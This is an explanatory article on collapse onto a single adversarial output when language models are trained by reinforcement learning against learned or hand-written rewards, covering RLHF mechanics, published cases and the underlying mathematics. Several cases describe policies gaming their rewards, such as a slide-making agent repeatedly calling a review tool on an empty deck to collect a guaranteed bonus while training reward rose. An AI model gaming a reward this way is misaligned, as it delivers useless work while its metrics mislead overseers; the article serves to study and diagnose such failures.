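# Collapse onto a single adversarial output in reinforcement learning against a learned reward model

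## Training a language model against learned ratings

Collapse onto a single adversarial output can occur when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI credited for ChatGPT. In RLHF, the language model learns to earn high scores from a second neural network, which has learned to imitate human ratings. When collapse occurs, the language model ends up writing one text, or one template with small changes, that the second network scores highly but people find worthless.

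A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and so to every complete text. Training on web pages teaches it to predict what people write, whether good or bad. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a task like "write a good summary", nobody can write down the scoring rule, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer.

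Training requires more scored outputs than people can practically rate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used two million scored outputs per training run. It had human judgements on only 5,000 sets of outputs for the simpler tasks and about 60,000 for summarisation. The second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements and then scores the other outputs in place of people.

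### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from the base model, which here means the language model before reinforcement learning. In current practice, developers have usually already tuned it to follow instructions. The model generates several outputs for the same prompt, each a complete sequence of tokens, and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers four outputs at a time, though pairs are now more common. They asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent scores on a fine numerical scale, but the choices were also noisy. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on which text had the most positive sentiment and 46% of the time on which summary was best.

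To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, which can be any real number. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. The figure is about 95% for a gap of 3 points and 50% for equal scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

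The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that gives out a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid x)$$

averaged over the data. In the example above, if the person did choose the summary with the score of 2, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past.

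The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. It also has no upper limit. Ziegler and colleagues set the zero and the unit by shifting and scaling the scores so that the base model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. An output with a score of 4 is then four standard deviations above the base model's average. The labelers may never have seen an output that scores so high, in which case the score is an extrapolation.

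### From a score to a changed model

The language model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. It defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and it starts as a copy of the base model. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and samples an output, the reward model scores the output, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to raise the average score.

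The usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods. For each sampled output they move the parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the output, the gradient is the direction that makes this output more likely, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the score the policy earns on average. Take four outputs to one prompt with scores of 0.5, 1, 1 and 3.5. The average is 1.5, so the last output gets a push upwards of size 2 and the other three get pushes downwards, including the two that scored 1, which may be perfectly decent answers. The method also never learns what a better answer would have looked like. It can only reweight what the policy happened to produce.

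Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, is a conservative version of this, with another network to estimate the baseline. The algorithm takes several small steps on each batch of outputs, and it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value at the start of the batch, commonly 20% either way. This limits how far the model moves on each batch but not how far it moves in total, since the next batch starts from wherever the last one finished.

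In RLHF for language models, an episode is usually one prompt and one output (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), though developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode. The output may run to hundreds of tokens, but it counts as a single action, receives one score, and has no influence on which prompt comes next. The environment is therefore just a supply of prompts plus the reward model. In most other reinforcement learning, the policy's actions change the situation it faces next. For example, when a controller balancing a pole on a cart pushes left, the pole tips, and the controller's next decision has to account for that.

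This loop can run without a person, and even a person who is in it may have no way to stop it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a run in which a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. The instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, though its text remained fluent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

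The method can work well. In the same project, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the base model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description.

### The KL penalty and entropy

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. The standard restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from the base model's. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with

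$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. If the policy has made some output a hundred times more probable than it was under the base model, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the output loses 0.46 from its score. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

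Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probability is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

It is zero when only one output is possible and about 6.9 when a thousand outputs are equally likely. The two quantities are related, because the KL divergence equals minus the entropy, minus the average of $\log \pi_0(y\mid x)$ over the policy's outputs. Charging for KL divergence thus pays the policy a little for staying spread out and a little for writing things the base model would find likely. This is why Ziegler and colleagues describe the penalty as doing the work of an entropy bonus as well as keeping the policy in the region where the reward model can be trusted. (The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form, a reweighted copy of the base model.)

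### Where learned reward models are still in use

Much of the recent progress in training language models has come from a different kind of reward, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that most current innovation involves this kind of reward, but he still describes preference training as a core stage, responsible for style and for preferences that are hard to specify. The last stage of the published recipe for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, combined the two, using checked rewards for reasoning problems and learned reward models for general requests.

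### Four things called mode collapse

In single-output collapse, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one output or template, regardless of the random draw and sometimes of the prompt, so its entropy is close to zero. The output is adversarial in that the reward model scores it highly but human raters would score it low. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern Branwen's account of trying in 2019 and 2020 to train GPT-2 on his own ratings of folk tunes, describes runs that ended on "typically eventually only one adversarial sample". Collapse of this kind happens only when the reward model has an error that training can find and the objective gives the policy too little incentive to keep producing other outputs.

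An exploitable reward model and collapse onto a single output can each occur without the other. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty often learn to write nonsense. This is evidence that the reward model is exploitable, but it doesn't show whether the nonsense is the same every time.

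A strange output with a high score is not necessarily adversarial, because human raters sometimes like it too. The GPT-2 summariser learned to copy whole sentences from the article. On one news dataset, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, against 96.7% in the human-written reference summaries. The labelers liked the copying, and OpenAI suspected that they were working fast and using it as a quick sign of accuracy. The reward model had therefore predicted their preferences correctly, and the copied summaries, though disappointing to the researchers, were not adversarial outputs in the sense used here. The summaries also varied with the article, so the policy had not collapsed onto a single output.

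People usually call what happened to the folk tunes "mode collapse", but the term causes a lot of confusion because they also use it for at least three other things.

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method best known for making images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures of, say, faces. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell those pictures from real photographs, and the generator trains to fool it. The real data have many peaks of probability, or modes. A collapsed generator covers only a few of them, so different random numbers produce much the same face, though that face may be very convincing. Branwen compares the policy to the generator and the reward model to the discriminator. The comparison describes the symptom well, but the mechanics differ. A discriminator keeps training on the generator's current output,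 so it can learn to recognise a face that comes up constantly as fake. A reward model often stays frozen while the policy trains. In runs where they collected fresh judgements, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times per run, which brings the two set-ups somewhat closer.

Diversity loss is a milder narrowing of the range of outputs, and each remaining output may be good. Casper and colleagues use "mode collapse" to mean this, and attribute it partly to the change of objective from prediction, which rewards a model for matching the spread of its training text, to reinforcement learning, which rewards it for giving high-scoring outputs high probability. They do not think the effect is always bad. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer is yes, it does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. Other uses need variety, as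 when a user wants a balance of men and women across many generated characters. An assistant that answers every question in the same cheerful tone has lost diversity but still answers the question, so a survey showing that most tuned models sound alike is weak evidence about how often training ends in single-output collapse.

Single-output collapse differs from repetition within one output, where the text degenerates into "the the the". Language models also do this after ordinary training on prediction, without a reward model. A reader can spot repetition in a single output, but detecting collapse requires comparing several outputs, preferably from several prompts. A policy could collapse onto one well-formed sentence that repeats nothing. In practice the two tend to occur together, since the outputs that fooled Branwen's reward model were mostly repetitive, and a log full of the same note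 can be a symptom of either.

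## Recorded cases of collapse

Few public records of single-output collapse exist, and most are only a paragraph or a page of an appendix. The most complete is *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, in which Gwern Branwen published collapsed outputs, all his ratings and the settings he changed. His project was small and failed, but these records let an outsider follow the failure from start to finish.

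### The folk tunes

Branwen had trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to write folk tunes in ABC notation, a plain-text format with a few header lines for the title, metre and key, followed by letters for the notes. The model tended to get stuck repeating itself. He expected a reward model to fix this fairly easily, since repetition is one of the simplest faults to detect. When OpenAI released the code from Ziegler and colleagues' project in September 2019, he adapted it to run on his two graphics cards. He began with poetry but soon gave it up, because poems took too long to rate and each was flawed in a different way.

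From November 2019 to January 2020 he went through about 23 rounds. In each round he trained the reward model on the ratings collected so far, ran PPO against it, and then rated tunes the policy had written. A script played about ten seconds of each of two tunes, and he pressed a key for the better one. He could manage about 200 pairs in an hour before he had to stop. He recorded 7,429 pairs in total over more than 40 hours of listening, though the pair count is somewhat too high because he entered each tie as two ratings, one win for each tune.

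The script also judged some pairs without Branwen. A tune lost automatically if the software could not turn it into audio, or if it contained a snippet from a blacklist of degenerate patterns that he kept by hand. These automatic ratings bring the total to 25,508 comparisons, about 71% of which involved no listening. Broken tunes made up most of the data by the end, and Branwen later worried that the reward model might have learned to detect faulty notation instead of dull tunes.

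His set-up differed from OpenAI's in ways that matter for judging the result. He cut the starting coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.15 to 0.02 because he thought the original value stopped the policy from exploring. The code also adjusts the coefficient during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, and he raised that target from 6 to 25. His GPUs could handle only 18 outputs per PPO batch, compared with OpenAI's 512, so each update used a much noisier estimate of which outputs were better than average. His outputs were also about ten times as long as OpenAI's, at 256 tokens.

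OpenAI's code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any output without a full stop in the right place, a shortcut meant to make excerpts of English easier to rate. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune in the music runs scored −1, and the policy had nothing to learn from until Branwen found and removed the rule.

Once training worked, it kept ending in collapse. The early PPO runs collapsed within about 3,000 iterations. Later ones took up to a day and sometimes lasted until about 9,000 iterations. Extra ratings may have delayed the collapse, although he was also changing other settings. Not all of the 23 rounds collapsed, because some runs crashed, he killed some by accident, and he stopped others when he saw warning signs such as falling policy entropy.

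He printed thirteen of the collapsed tunes. Most open with a plausible header, and their titles vary, but they contain hardly any music. "MollySeven" and "Jenny" consist almost entirely of the note C at half length, repeated until the output reaches its length limit. "CreamPot" repeats the same note with bar lines added. "Portsmouth" and "Jovano, Jovanke" both open with a long run of Cs and then move among two or three other notes. The last three tunes, which may come from a different run, repeat G instead. In one of them the Gs extend into the header, where the metre is given as "g".

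Random sampling still determined the title but had little effect on what followed, so the policy had collapsed onto a template. How it would have responded to other prompts is unknown because every tune started from the same prompt, the two-token marker that opens any ABC file.

Branwen collected more than a hundred snippets from tunes like these for his blacklist, and still the runs collapsed, usually onto something slightly different from the time before. The reward model was itself a small GPT-2, and he remarked on its apparent inability to pick up exact repetition as a general pattern. That was the fault he had expected it to catch first. (He did think that repetition became rarer in the tunes from before a collapse.)

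OpenAI had not reported this problem, so he went back to its stronger KL penalty. Under the weak penalty, the curves in his training logs had gone through what he called a gradual "double bounce" before the policy collapsed. Under the full penalty, they held steady for a long time before an abrupt collapse. He shows only one log of each kind, which is too little to tell how much of the difference came from the penalty. But the second log shows that steady training curves do not rule out a later collapse.

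For the final test he stopped a run by hand at about 7,000 iterations, shortly before he expected it to collapse, and compared its tunes with those of the model before reinforcement learning. He listened to 20 seconds of each tune, blind and in random order, and preferred the reinforcement-learning tune in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (he reports about 46%). If each tune were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the test is good evidence against a large improvement but weak evidence that training made the tunes worse. The two sets of tunes also came from slightly different sampling settings, which could account for a few of the losses. Because he stopped the run early, the test measured the best policy he could get and excluded the collapsed ones.

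Branwen mainly suspected that he had failed where Ziegler and colleagues had succeeded because he had too few ratings. The OpenAI team had needed about 60,000 for summarisation, and he could not buy many more because he estimated that a million would take a paid labeler over 8,000 hours. He also regretted how he had paired the tunes. In OpenAI's tasks, the outputs in a comparison continued the same opening, so a choice between them reflected a fairly small difference. He had paired unrelated tunes, so each choice gave the reward model much less information. He never searched the settings systematically, and he wondered whether the learning rate had been wrong throughout. The tiny batches could also have made things worse, though he does not list them. He had no way to separate these explanations afterwards.

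The case shows that the failure happens, what it looks like, and that a KL penalty at the strength OpenAI used did not prevent it in this set-up. Because of these limitations, it is not evidence of how often a well-resourced laboratory would encounter the same failure.

### Weddings and bad policies

OpenAI had at least two cases of its own, though it published much less about them.

The first case is known only from an anecdote by Paul Christiano. While he was at OpenAI, a team there accidentally trained a GPT policy for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. The prompts came from a dataset of fiction and had nothing to do with weddings, but the policy steered every story to a wedding party, usually through a reasonable transition. At least once, it instead ended the original story, inserted a section break and started a new story about a wedding.

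The collapse probably happened because the reward model measured sentiment poorly and scored weddings with far more confidence than other happy events. It also scored only how positive the text was, so a wedding would have earned the highest reward whether or not it followed from the story's beginning.

This case is less clear-cut than the folk tunes. The stories were readable and their wording varied. A person asked "is this positive?" would probably have said yes, so it is debatable how adversarial the outputs were. A reader would object to the repeated weddings. Nobody has published the stories, the length of the run or the strength of the KL penalty, so the case is a useful illustration but weak evidence.

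In the second case, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a follow-up to the GPT-2 work. In an appendix they printed summaries from a policy that had been optimised too far against its reward model. The summaries share a template, down to the spelling mistakes. Repeatedly, somebody "postponees" something, this is "negatively effecting" something else, the word "thoghtwise" appears, and the writer calls some policy stupid, demands that it change and adds "pls halp".

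No human rater would choose that over a plain summary, so these outputs were adversarial in a way that the weddings perhaps were not. They also kept some connection to the prompt, because the policy filled the template with details from each post, and a reader can often work out roughly what the post was about. This makes sense given what each reward model was scoring. One way of writing apparently worked for every prompt, though a fixed text would not have, because a summary has to match its post to score well.

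Like Branwen's tunes, the template had a part that varied (the title in the tunes, the details of the post in the template) and a fixed part that contained the fault.

### Collapse under other kinds of reward

A policy can also collapse onto a single output in training that uses no learned model of human preferences. Two recent cases show this and help separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

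Both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline. The original form also divides the difference between each output's score and the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to make business slide decks. The model worked as an agent, calling one of 14 software tools per turn, for up to 35 turns, to search the web, write and edit slides, and so on. After each call, the reward was the change in the deck's quality plus a fixed amount: 0.01 for a call that succeeded, −0.02 for one that failed and 0.1 for finishing properly. Fixed rules measured part of the quality, and another language model scored the rest.

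The `review_deck` tool reports on the state of the deck without changing it. Calling it always counts as a success, even when there are no slides. Each call therefore earned a guaranteed 0.01, while a call that tried to write a slide could fail.

| Checkpoint | Average training reward | Decks completed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | −0.66 (steps 150–199) | 95.8% | Made complete decks, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1 |
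| Step 300 | −0.38 (steps 250–299) | 0% | Made two useful calls, then reviewed the deck 33 times |
| Step 1,000 | about −0.1 (from step 500) | 0% | Reviewed an empty deck 35 times |

The training reward kept improving while the agent became useless. Someone who looked only at the average reward would have thought the last checkpoint was the best. The rewards varied widely around step 300 because some of the original model's behaviour remained. The researchers first took this spread as a sign of healthy variety, and found its cause when they tested that checkpoint.

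By the end the agent was collecting 0.35 per episode (35 × 0.01). A deck of the quality it made at step 200 would have earned about twice that. The policy had settled on a small, safe reward and stopped trying the risky calls that led to a larger one.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the collapse to the flat 0.01 bonus for a successful call, the lack of a KL penalty (they had set β to zero) and the group size of two. With only two outputs in a group, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between them. The researchers had chosen to reward changes in quality partly because of a theorem that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem does not cover the flat bonus, which is what the agent collapsed onto.

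In the second case the reward was sound. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a model of the same size to predict how people choose between gambles. One problem offers a choice between \$27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of \$25 and a 10% chance of \$92. About 71% of people took the gamble. The model wrote out some reasoning and then predicted this percentage, and its reward was one minus the size of the error.

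Under the original version of GRPO, the model came to write the same reasoning for every problem. It calculated the expected value of each option, then predicted 50% regardless of the values. On the problem above, that answer earns a reward of 0.79. The most common split in the data was 50–50, which Zhu and colleagues think may have contributed to the collapse.

They tried two other ways of scoring the error and a bonus for varied predictions. None of these worked, but removing the division by the standard deviation did. When the outputs in a group all score nearly the same, this division magnifies the tiny differences between them, which gives those problems too much influence over training. Without it, the model learned to predict people's choices well, and its mean squared error on new problems was 0.015, compared with 0.069 before training. With the same model, data and type of reward,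 this one step in the optimiser determined whether the policy collapsed.

In a control experiment from the same project, the researchers replaced the human data with random percentages. The model collapsed to 50% even with the corrected optimiser, and its reasoning decayed into gibberish in several languages. In this case 50% was the right answer, because no prediction has a smaller expected error when the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Reasoning could not improve on that answer, so the reward did not favour keeping the reasoning intelligible. When a policy gives one answer to everything, an observer therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether it failed to learn or correctly learned that there was nothing else to learn.

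The slide agent exploited a mistake in a hand-written rule, and the 50% prediction received the correct score, so neither is an adversarial output in the sense used for the folk tunes. Both cases are evidence that removing the reward model's errors would not, by itself, rule out collapse.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

Every case above ended in output that nobody would want. The best-known argument about "mode collapse" in language models concerned a milder problem in a model that many people used and liked.

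In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, noticed that its answers varied little. When they asked whether bugs are real, its answer was nearly always that there is no one answer to this question, in nearly the same words. It gave many of those words a probability above 99%. When they asked for a random number up to 100, it produced 97 far more often than chance would predict. When they raised the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities during sampling, the answers changed little at moderately high values and became incoherent at very high ones.

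People attributed this to RLHF, and that explanation spread widely before it turned out that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had fine-tuned it with ordinary prediction training on samples that people had rated highly. The observations were still valid, but they were not evidence about reinforcement learning.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from the AI company Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and with the base model behind both. The RLHF model did not share text-davinci-002's fixation on the number 97. Over four prompts asking for a random number, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models. The post also repeated a test in which text-davinci-002 had continued the opening of a story and kept making the narrator walk out early. An older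 GPT-3 model without such tuning ended the story with somebody leaving in six of ten attempts, although these were run at a low temperature, which reduces variety in any model.

The post suggests that the difference comes from the KL penalty's effect on entropy, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. That is plausible, but OpenAI had published few details of how it trained either model. The post also cites contrary evidence from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published soon after the experiments. The report showed that the tuned model was less well calibrated than the base model, meaning that its stated probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

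A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the experiment had measured the wrong thing. It measured the entropy of one token, the number, but a set of outputs can be highly repetitive even when each token is uncertain. In the commenter's example, the events leading up to the wedding party may vary widely, so a graph of token entropy might look normal even though every story ends at a wedding party.

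The objection is a good one, and it reaches further than the single token. One of the commenter's suggestions was to measure entropy over longer sequences. But the entropy of a whole output is just the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

$$H(y\mid x)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[H(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big].$$

Suppose a policy always writes the same story about a wedding but picks evenly between two synonyms at a hundred places in it. Its entropy is 100 × log 2, or about 69. A policy that picks evenly among a thousand different stories has an entropy of about 6.9. Low entropy did indicate a problem in Branwen's runs, where the policy was repeating the same notes, but it would be a poor way to detect a policy that repeats a plot in different words.

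Comparing the meanings of the outputs should work better. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The post's author replied that they had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because completions that looked alike had embeddings that were far apart. The argument therefore ended without a measurement that both sides accepted. The commenter could cite only their experience that text-davinci-002 would write many kinds of verse on request, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept producing the same cheerful sort of poem.

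### Measurements of diversity loss

Later work with better measures mostly supports the commenter. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict good example answers. They sampled many outputs for the same prompt and scored how much these differed in wording and meaning. RLHF substantially reduced this variety, and on some measures it also made answers to different prompts more alike. However, the RLHF models coped better with prompts unlike those they had trained on.

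Counting repeated outputs is sometimes enough to detect collapse. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and 25 jokes made up over 90% of the responses. The jokes did work, though, so someone who asked for only one would have had no reason to complain.

Models newer than the ones in those studies still show this narrowing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked a large range of these newer models open-ended questions from real users. Each model tended to repeat itself when asked the same question again. Models from different developers also gave strikingly similar answers, which is hard to explain by an accident in any one training run. The study compared finished models whose developers had used many kinds of training and often overlapping data, so it cannot show how much of the similarity comes from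 reinforcement learning.

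## Why one output is the optimum and repetition goes unpunished

When developers train a policy only to raise its average score, the objective does not reward varied outputs. The best policy writes the top-scoring output every time, however good the reward model is. This can be proved in a few lines. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the result to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models.

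### The optimum of expected reward

Take a single prompt and leave out the KL penalty for now. If the policy gives output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the reward model gives it the score $r(y)$, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

Each probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed number, so $J$ is linear in the probabilities. Since they sum to 1, $J$ is a weighted average of the scores, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest score in it. Write $y^*$ for the top-scoring output. The policy's shortfall is then

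$$r(y^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y^*)-r(y)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

Each term is the probability of an output times the gap between its score and the highest score. The sum is zero only if the policy assigns zero probability to every output that scores below the highest. So if a single output has the highest score, the only optimal policy produces that output every time and has zero entropy.

Suppose a prompt has eleven possible outputs, of which ten score 0.90 and one scores 0.91. A policy that spreads its probability evenly earns 0.9009 on average, and a policy that always writes the top scorer earns 0.91. The gain is only about 0.009, but the objective has no penalty for repetition to offset it. Every percentage point of probability moved from a 0.90 output to the 0.91 output adds the same 0.0001. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means that people would prefer the top scorer 50.25%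 of the time, yet this gap, which the reward model estimated from noisy ratings, determines the whole distribution.

Suppose a correction to the reward model lowers the top-scoring output's reward by 0.05, to 0.86. The other ten outputs are now tied for the highest reward, at 0.90. A policy earns 0.90 whether it divides its probability evenly among them or puts all of it on one, so the correction doesn't encourage variety.

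Ties like this are normal when a program checks the answer and gives 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The expected reward is then the total probability of all the correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, note that a policy that always gives the same correct answer and one that gives every correct answer equally often both earn the maximum reward of 1, and that the gradient does not distinguish between them.

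*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes optimising expected reward as suppressing "equally valid alternatives", and this often does happen in training. In an experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), for example, a base model could answer database questions in five styles, but after training with GRPO, most of its answers to each question were in one style. If the styles were equally likely to be correct, though, the objective did not favour any of them, so something else in the training process must have led the model to one.

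A learned reward model can give any real number as a score, so exact ties are rare. Two summaries that people would find equally good will nearly always get slightly different scores. One output therefore usually scores highest, and the objective favours it over the others, if only slightly.

When the goal is defined as an expected sum of rewards, some optimal policy is always deterministic, a consequence that GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) call well known in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves that when the reward for a single token is the log-probability a language model gives it, always choosing the most probable token is optimal. Deterministic policies cause no trouble in most of reinforcement learning. For example, a controller that balances a pole should push the same way whenever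 the pole is in the same position. Korbak and colleagues think the trouble comes from treating a language model as a policy, which is meant to choose the best action, when it is also a generative model, which is meant to reproduce a whole range of text.

Korbak and colleagues stress that the proof does not assume any errors in the reward model. If the scores matched human judgement exactly, the optimum would still be a single output, but it would be the best one instead of an adversarial one. They also rule out poor exploration as the cause, because the optimum would be the same if training sampled evenly from every possible text.

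Korbak and colleagues go further and claim that maximising the reward alone unavoidably leads to collapse. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue, code generation and several other tasks. These reports are evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but lower diversity is much less extreme than collapse onto a single output, and the loss of fluency suggests that errors in the reward were also involved. The algebra describes only the policy that perfect optimisation would produce. Real training usually stops well before that point, and it can also converge on a different policy, as it did when the slide-making agent learned to collect a small, safe reward.

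### One output per prompt or one for all prompts

With many prompts, the expected reward is an average over prompts $x$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big].$$

The policy's output does not affect which prompt comes next, so a sufficiently flexible policy can maximise the inner sum for each prompt separately. The optimum is therefore one output per prompt, and this is the same output for all prompts only if one text scores highest on every prompt.

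One output is more likely to be the optimum for every prompt when the score depends little on the prompt. The reward model behind the wedding stories scored text without regard to the prompt, so one text could score close to the top for every story. By contrast, the best summary of one Reddit post is a poor summary of another.

Templates fall between these two cases. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen imagines a string "XYZ" that gets the maximum score from the reward model, either by itself or attached to any other text. If such a string exists, every output that contains it ties for the top score. The policy must include the string to get that score, but the rest of the output can vary, or follow the prompt if the score requires that. This would explain why the collapsed folk tunes and the Reddit summaries mix fixed and varying parts, but it is a guess about what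 those reward models had learned, since nobody has isolated the string in either case.

A policy that has collapsed onto one output per prompt can look healthy because different prompts still produce different outputs. The problem appears only when somebody samples the same prompt several times. Collapse onto one output for all prompts is easier to notice.

A policy can collapse onto one output across prompts even when separate outputs would score higher. Zhu and colleagues' model, for example, predicted 50% for every problem. To see how a generic output can be favoured for a while, suppose there are two equally common prompts, and an output written for either one scores 0.95 on that prompt and 0.20 on the other. A generic output scores 0.93 on both. The best policy gives each prompt its own output and scores 0.95. But a policy that has not yet learned to tell the prompts apart averages only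 0.575 with a specialised output and 0.93 with the generic one. Once it has settled on the generic output, learning to tell the prompts apart would raise its score by only 0.02.

### Repetition across outputs

The reward model scores each output given only its prompt, with no record of earlier outputs. In the first example, the ten-thousandth copy of the top-scoring text therefore gets the same 0.91 as the first. Ten thousand copies receive a total reward of 9,100, while ten thousand outputs spread over the other ten texts receive 9,000. A person reading the whole log would object to the repetition long before the end, but no one reads the log this way during training.

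Branwen wrote of his own runs that the environment "has no memory", so it cannot penalise the policy for repeating itself. If one string always gets the maximum score, the policy gains no reward by learning anything else. He compared this to a GAN, where a generator that fools the discriminator with a single image has found a completely valid solution. He noted that finding one path to a high reward is fine for most reinforcement learning problems, but he had wanted samples from the full range of good tunes.

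His ratings also did not reflect how often a tune had come up, because he deleted exact duplicates before rating the outputs of a run. This was sensible, since his time for rating was limited. Keeping the duplicates would not have helped much, because each rating recorded which of two tunes was better, and a copy of a good tune is as good as the original.

Repetition inside a single output is a different problem. When a tune consists of one note repeated eighty times, the repetition is in the reward model's input, so the model can learn to give the tune a low score. Branwen's reward model failed at this, but more ratings, a larger network or a simple rule might have fixed it. He considered running each tune through the compression program gzip and failing any that shrank too much, because repetitive text compresses well, but he never got round to adding this rule.

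That rule would have caught many of his collapsed tunes. It would have missed a policy that wrote the same pleasant and varied tune every time, because each copy would compress no more than an ordinary tune does. To catch that policy, he would have needed to compress a hundred tunes joined together. Likewise, a reward model that scores one output at a time cannot detect repetition across outputs, however much it is trained, because its input doesn't include the other outputs.

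The reward model can penalize repetition only within a single output. If a user asks for ten jokes in one reply, it can penalize a repeated joke, but it can't do so when ten users each ask for one joke and all get the same one.

Most measurements that developers watch during training have the same limitation. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a policy in collapse whose reward is rising, whose KL divergence has levelled off and whose individual outputs all score well. Only measurements over many outputs reveal the collapse, such as their diversity or how well the policy handles rephrased prompts, and most standard RLHF training does not include these. A language model judge can detect some of it, but only if someone sets it up to assess diversity. The paper assumes that the repeated outputs are good by the measures in use, whereas a person who read just one adversarial output would know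 that something was wrong.

### What would make variety pay

Variety raises the policy's reward only if an output's score depends on other outputs or on the policy's own probabilities. For example, the scorer could keep a record of past outputs and deduct 0.02 for each earlier copy of the one it is scoring. The second copy of the highest-scoring output would then get 0.89, less than any of the ten alternatives, so the policy would get a higher reward by switching to one of them.

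A policy that could read the same record would not need randomness, because it could always choose the best output it had not yet overused. This is possible within one conversation, where the model's context includes its earlier replies. A model that answers thousands of separate users has no such record, so it can avoid repeating itself only by choosing at random.

Another way is to score several outputs together, but this does not work with every rule for combining the scores. Adding the scores changes nothing, since the total is still highest when every output is the top scorer. Developers sometimes score a batch by its best member, because they plan to generate several attempts and keep one. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a policy with no randomness is still optimal under that rule. A batch of identical copies of the top scorer contains the top scorer, so no other batch can score higher.

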